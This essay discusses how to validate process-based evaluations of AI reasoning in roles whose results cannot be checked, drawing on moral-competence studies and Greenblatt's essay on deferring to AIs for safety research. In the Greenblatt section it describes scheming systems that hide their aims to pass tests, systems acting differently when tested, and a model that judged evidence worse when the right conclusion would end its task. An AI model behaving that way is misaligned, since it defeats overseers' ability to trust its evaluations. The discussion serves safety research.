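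To address that problem, the hospital could add a second reasoning task and keep both the task and its rubric secret. For example, besides asking for a differential, it might ask models to explain what change in a waiting patient would make them revise the patient's category. A model that had learned only the form of a differential would probably do badly. A good diagnostician might also do badly, because competence at one task often fails to carry over to another. The hospital would therefore need to give both tests to models trained on neither, to estimate how large a gap between the scores to expect. Secrecy would also prevent outside experts from correcting the rubric.

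## Roles whose results cannot be checked

A hospital that installs a triage model can eventually find out how well it works, because doctors can compare the urgency category it gave each patient with what happened to that patient. The hospital might also want a model to advise families, for example on whether an unconscious 84-year-old man should stay on a ventilator. Even if relatives and doctors know everything that happened afterwards, they may still disagree about what they should have done.

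The case for judging by process is strongest in a role like this, because reviewers can learn so little from the outputs. If ethicists divide evenly over the ventilator, a model's recommendation shows only which half it agrees with. But reviewers can check whether the model asked what the man had said about life support, and whether it treated a small chance of recovery as no chance. Process evidence is also attractive when a right answer exists but comes too late. For example, a government has to choose a strategy to prevent a nuclear war before it can find out whether the strategy works.

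Process evidence can be the best evidence available in these roles and still be weak, because the lack of results also makes a process score hardest to validate here. Suppose the hospital uses ethicists' recommendations as its criterion, with a reliability of 0.2, and its reasoning test has a reliability of 0.8. A true correlation of 0.7 would then appear as 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.28, and the hospital would need about 50 models to distinguish it from zero. The hospital could not safely correct for the unreliable criterion, because the correction is valid only if the ethicists' disagreements are random errors around a right answer. They may disagree because no single answer is right, or most of them may lean towards the same wrong one.

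### A model as moral adviser

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence in language models. They distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed co-author Joshua May, quotes their main claim that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

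The claim depends on the words "at scale". An adviser with millions of users will meet dilemmas that no test contained, so this is the earlier argument about coverage applied to a role where coverage is always poor. The claim is plausible, but checking it would mean comparing competence scores with later moral performance, which again requires an agreed standard of good performance.

Competence is also hard to measure. Haas and colleagues call one obstacle the *facsimile problem*. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains it, nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning it displays. Models are trained on the standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer to a familiar dilemma may be an imitation. Haas and colleagues therefore call for adversarial questions that models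 have not seen and that a model relying on imitation is likely to get wrong. One example is a case of artificial insemination that complicates a family's relationships.

Another obstacle is *moral multidimensionality*, meaning that many considerations interact and their importance depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week doesn't matter. The roadmap proposes varying the details of a question, some morally relevant and some not. In the ventilator case, the advice should change if the man's past instruction changes from "keep me alive whatever happens" to "never put me on a machine", but not if he is moved to a different ward. Responding correctly to both kinds of change is evidence of competence, so these tests can count for a model as well as against it. The roadmap also recommends varying the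 format of questions. In one study it cites, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they were asked for a brief open response or offered multiple choices.

These tests require someone to decide which details are relevant, and people disagree about that too. Some think the family's wishes matter in their own right, while others think they matter only as evidence of what the patient would want. An evaluator who builds one of these views into the test will fail models that reason well from the other. The roadmap discusses this as the problem of pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and fields, and Haas and colleagues suggest that a global initiative may be needed to develop evaluations for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, that a model can answer from several incompatible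 moral standpoints without holding a stable one. A family that consulted such a model twice might get advice based on two different moralities.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* turns the call for adversarial tests into a method. It draws on argumentation theory, which classifies common patterns of argument and lists critical questions for each. For example, if a model cites a doctor's opinion, an examiner can ask whether the doctor specializes in that condition. In theory, imitated reasoning should break down when an examiner challenges its individual steps. But a fluent model may be able to defend almost any step, and the paper acknowledges how hard it is to tell good moral reasoning from rhetoric that justifies a verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring structural conditions for competence, without comparing the model's answers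 with people's. This avoids choosing whose morality is correct, but a model could meet such conditions and still give terrible advice.

### When nobody points out what matters

Most tests of moral reasoning give the model the relevant details, which a real adviser would have to find. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' moral competence. All but one scored verdicts, and 33 asked for justifications. Only one required models to pick out the relevant details from raw information, and only three tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more. A real adviser needs both abilities. For example, a daughter giving a long account of her father's illness may mention an important detail only in passing, such as that he once tore up a consent form.

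Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what difference this preparation makes. They first gave 12 moral dilemmas from published research to six models and to members of the public, and selected the best of four to six human answers to each dilemma. Then 590 other people, none with expert training in ethics, compared pairs of answers on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Models rated significantly better than the human answers |
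|---|---|
| Identifying morally relevant features | 4 of 6 |
| Weighting their importance | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons why they matter | 1 of 6 |
| Combining the reasons into a judgement | 1 of 6 |
| Identifying further information that could matter | 4 of 6 |

No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any dimension. But the advantages were small. The analysis gives each source of answers a strength β, and the probability that a judge prefers source A to source B is

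P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

The largest advantage was GPT-4o's 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

For a second experiment, the team drew 12 new cases from an unpublished collection of everyday narratives. They removed morally loaded language, included irrelevant details, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. Several models now did significantly worse than people at identifying what was morally important. Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. However, no model could have seen the new cases in training, so some of the decline may have come from the loss of familiar material.

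A later study by the same group had more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 short cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features of each. They then repeated the cases with unrelated emotional stories, irrelevant details or old chat histories added. The models often listed a different number of features, but the lists stayed similar enough in meaning to pass the team's threshold.

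The method needs no grader. Software converts each list into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how close the two versions are. If a language model marked the lists, the evaluator would first have to know that the model could itself recognize moral features, and the team compares this to "having the students mark each other's homework". The software's comparison shows whether the lists are stable but not whether they are right, and the team relies on earlier research for the claim that models do well on the plain cases. The software might also count a list as similar if it lost only the torn-up consent form but kept nine other features.

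The two studies are less contradictory than they look. In 2025 the team removed the language that signalled a moral issue. In 2026 the team had GPT-5.4 write the cases, favoured those whose wording expressed a moral theme most clearly, and then added noise around them. Newer models may therefore be good at ignoring distractions but less good at noticing a moral issue that nobody has signalled, which is the ability the daughter's story tests.

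Listing the right features also does not guarantee a stable judgement. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a finding by Shaw and colleagues that incidental emotional text can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Zhu and Lazar took their own emotional stories from that research, though they may have tested different models. Together, the two results suggest that a distraction can leave a model's list of considerations intact and still affect how it weighs them.

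### An AI system trusted with safety research

Some roles produce results only after it is too late to choose someone else. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers AI systems that do virtually all of the work of making their successors safe, handling other risks from AI and choosing a strategy. People could not check much of this work, since reviewing several years of conceptual research might take them years. Some of the decisions, such as whether to build a more capable system, are also too dangerous to test by trying them.

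Greenblatt suggests aiming for a system whose abilities, judgement and epistemics (how it forms and revises beliefs) match those of top human experts. The system should be well calibrated and open-minded, avoid motivated reasoning, think of important considerations, and decide well when feedback is scarce. It must also apply these abilities in earnest throughout the equivalent of years of work. It need not be perfect at first if it can improve the judgement of its successors, though he is unsure how good it must be at the start to do this.

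One objection is that today's experts disagree strongly about AI safety, so many of them must be wrong. Greenblatt replies that evidence can clarify many disputes, and that AI systems could pursue several strategies at once. He thinks errors no worse than those of reasonable experts might make the work several times slower without ruining it. He also suggests combining different experts' ways of reasoning.

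In the forum discussion, one critic pointed out that the experts do not combine their views in this way. They each act on their own judgement, some helping AI companies and others trying to hinder them. If experts share a bias against taking their peers' views into account, a system modelled on them could share it. Greenblatt answered that he had allowed for such biases when he judged that expert-level epistemics would probably be enough. But he conceded that companies might prefer their own way of reasoning to a combination, which would be a political obstacle to building such a system.

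Greenblatt's proposals for testing assume that developers have separately ruled out *scheming*, in which a system hides its real aims in order to pass tests and gain power later. A capable schemer would try to reason well on every test, so good scores could not show that it was trustworthy. Greenblatt thinks that ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in reaching, for example, 95 per cent confidence. He also sets aside other problems that would make the tests misleading, such as tampered training data or a system that behaves differently because it knows it is being tested.

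Another critic questioned whether better reasoning is always a good sign, even in a system that is not yet scheming. Such a system might have aims that conflict with people's without realizing it. Skill at abstract reasoning could lead it to discover the conflict and start scheming, in which case a higher score would be a warning. Nobody has measured how likely this is, but the possibility means that a higher process score could indicate greater suitability in some systems and lower suitability in others.

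With scheming set aside, Greenblatt describes several ways to collect evidence:

- **Work tests** give the system samples of the actual research, starting with problems small enough for people to check. Employers learn a lot from such trials because they know how human workers tend to vary. They know much less about how AI systems vary.
- **Interviews and exams** examine one ability at a time. For example, an evaluator might see whether the system reaches the same judgement as experts on a narrow conceptual problem, or can defend a different one.
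- **Unpublished research** offers problems whose answers the system is unlikely to have read. Greenblatt suggests work held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study risks from AI. A system might reproduce the findings or improve on them.
- **Analogous domains** let the system attempt open-ended research in a field that people understand well enough to check.

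The research organisations' findings are an imperfect answer key because their researchers may have been wrong, and a system that reproduces the findings would share any mistakes. If a system reaches a different conclusion, someone still has to judge whose argument is better.

Long test projects are easier to run than to judge. If a system works 50 times as fast as a person, a month-long test covers about four years of human work. Greenblatt thinks developers could feasibly run a test a fifth as long as the period of real use, so the system would have to keep performing well for only five times as long as it was tested. But people might need many months to decide whether the test project was any good.

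Greenblatt would use quick proxies for most purposes. A developer might have one model judge how closely another's answers to difficult questions match those of human experts. If a change in training raises the share of matching answers from 60 to 70 per cent, the system has probably improved. Neither figure shows whether it could be trusted to make decisions about building its successor, because nobody knows what share would be high enough. Greenblatt would occasionally run slower, more accurate tests to estimate the system's absolute level of competence. He also warns that optimizing for closeness to human answers would eventually make a system worse, since the best answer may differ from the human one.

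Greenblatt does not expect these tests to provide high confidence, and predicts "a huge mess" if a company has only a few months for them. His essay calls for developers to start building more of the tests in advance. He thinks a company might reasonably defer to a system it has not tested well if every other option is more dangerous. In the earlier formula for the hospital's choice, this means that wrongly rejecting a suitable system would do great harm, which lowers the probability of suitability needed to accept the system but does not strengthen the evidence that it is suitable.

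### Whether arguments are easier to judge than conclusions

Graders can test the moral adviser and the safety researcher only if they can recognize good reasoning without knowing the right conclusion. The conceptual-arguments dataset depends on the same assumption. Cooper and colleagues support it by observing that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, yet people on both sides accept many of the same arguments as important. For this reason, philosophy textbooks teach arguments more than conclusions.

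Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if it produces the most total welfare. Suppose Alice defends the theory and Bob objects that it gives no clear answers when amounts of welfare are infinite. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and people can agree on this whether or not they are utilitarians. Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to judge when such context is available. Their raters' experience supports this, since many of the disagreements were about what a text meant or what background knowledge to assume.

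However, some arguments are hard to judge separately from their conclusions. One position in the dataset holds that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. A critique argues that it is counterintuitive to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave this critique overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, and hours of discussion did not resolve the difference. They disagreed about how compelling the example was, and a person's reaction to such an example often correlates with their view of the conclusion.

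Cooper and colleagues found that intuitions caused much less disagreement than interpretation did, though they note that other raters might have produced a different result. Intuitions could easily cause more disagreement about a moral adviser. People can check whether an argument about the ventilator is consistent, but many such arguments eventually depend on whether a longer life seems worth the suffering it would involve, and judging that is very close to judging the conclusion.

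Even perfect judges of arguments may reach false conclusions. In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that continents move. Critics correctly argued that the forces he suggested were far too weak, and many geologists rejected the idea for decades. The continents do move, but other forces drive them. A system that scored well for finding the flaw could still have given poor advice about whether continents move. To support the step from good arguments to good conclusions, Cooper and colleagues point out that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments, but this does not show how often the method works.

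### When graders share a mistake

Agreement between graders is reassuring only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose each grader's error has variance σ², and a share ρ of it is common to all of them. The error in the average of n graders then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

If graders share half the variance in their errors, using five graders instead of one lowers the variance by 40 per cent, and adding more can never lower it by more than 50 per cent. Discussion can also correct individual mistakes while leaving shared ones in place. The raters of conceptual arguments agreed much more closely after their meetings, which suggests that they had corrected individual mistakes, but they would have agreed just as closely about a mistake they all shared.

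Patients' outcomes can expose a mistake that all the assessors of triage reasoning share, but in a role without such outcomes the mistake becomes part of the standard. A panel of educated men in Aristotle's Athens might have agreed that an argument against slavery was weak, because its premise that enslaved people matter as much as free ones seemed plainly false to them. The panel would have marked a model down for reasoning better than they did, and training a model on their scores would have taught it to defend slavery skilfully.

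When a model scores poorly, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the standard. *MOREBENCH* scores models' moral reasoning against experts' rubrics, and Zhu and Lazar argue that the low scores partly reflect the rubrics. They found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement that rubrics be general. Rewriting them to meet that requirement raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

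Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics, as the experts had. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics captured 89.0 per cent of the content of the experts' rubrics, although its ordinary answers had satisfied only 70.9 per cent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models know about more considerations than they mention when asked for advice.

This is good evidence of knowledge but weaker evidence of reasoning. The small model LLaMA 3.1 8B captured 86.2 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6, although its ordinary answers scored 18 points lower. Most models seem able to write a long list of considerations, and Zhu and Lazar accept that organizing them into a sound answer is a different task. A rubric that follows its own rules more closely is probably better, but no independent record of good moral advice exists to confirm this, a problem that affects their revised scores and the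 whole debate.

Greenblatt suggests a way to detect whether a system has learned its graders' mistakes. Developers could deliberately train one version with poor oversight, such as hurried graders, and have careful graders assess it. They could repeat this with gradually better oversight to see how much the system's behaviour depends on the quality of its graders. If careful graders are satisfied even with the version trained by hurried ones, there is some reason to hope that the final version will not inherit the careful graders' own errors. This works only where more careful grading is more accurate. Greenblatt acknowledges that in philosophy, extra effort does not produce a highly accurate answer, so even the most careful graders available may make the same mistakes as the hurried ones.

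### Validation by analogy

An evaluator who cannot check results in one field can measure how well process scores predict results in another where they can, and assume that the relationship carries over. Greenblatt's example is string theory, which physicists have already studied extensively. Developers could train a system on data that excludes this research, or that ends before it began, and see how much progress the system makes by itself. Physicists could then compare its reasoning with what they now know.

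The comparison fails if traces of the later research remain in the training data, because the system may then recall results that it appears to discover. A more basic difficulty is that the checkable field is useful because its results can be checked, which is also how it differs from the uncheckable one. Mathematicians have learned which steps to distrust from proofs that failed, while ethicists rarely get such corrections. The same rubric, applied with equal care, could therefore predict correct results in mathematics but very little in ethics.

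Using several fields helps, especially if they differ in how much feedback people get. For example, graders could rate arguments in three fields without knowing the answers, and an evaluator could later compare the ratings with the answers.

| Field | How soon people learn the answer | Correlation in study 1 | Correlation in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost at once | 0.7 | 0.5 |
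| Medical diagnosis | Days or weeks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long-range forecasting | Years | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In these invented results, the first study would give reason to expect a correlation below 0.3 in ethics, where people may never learn the answer. The second would give more hope that good reasoning is equally valuable everywhere. In either case, the evaluator would be extrapolating beyond the fields studied.

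The two roles also demand things that the analogous fields may not. Greenblatt expects good strategic decisions to depend more on a system's aims than success at research in another field does. A string theorist has little to gain from one equation being right rather than another, but a system deciding whether its developer should slow down may face pressure to reach a convenient answer. The earlier cybersecurity incidents, in which a model judged evidence less accurately when the right conclusion would have ended its task, suggest that this difference matters.

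The hospital could partly test the moral adviser by asking the model to predict what each unconscious patient would want, then comparing its predictions with what the patients who recover say. This would show whether the model draws sensible conclusions from evidence such as a daughter's story or a torn-up form. But the patients who recover may have wanted different things from those who don't, and some may change their minds because they survived. The test also covers only what patients want, not how to weigh that against other people's interests.

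Forecasting may be the checkable task most similar to strategic decision-making, since it requires judgement under uncertainty and some outcomes are known within months. Greenblatt suggests giving a system that has never trained on forecasting a large budget and asking it to predict as accurately as possible. It would have to decide which methods to use, how to divide its effort and how far to trust its own conclusions. If developers train the system on forecasting first, a good result may show only that it has learned to forecast.
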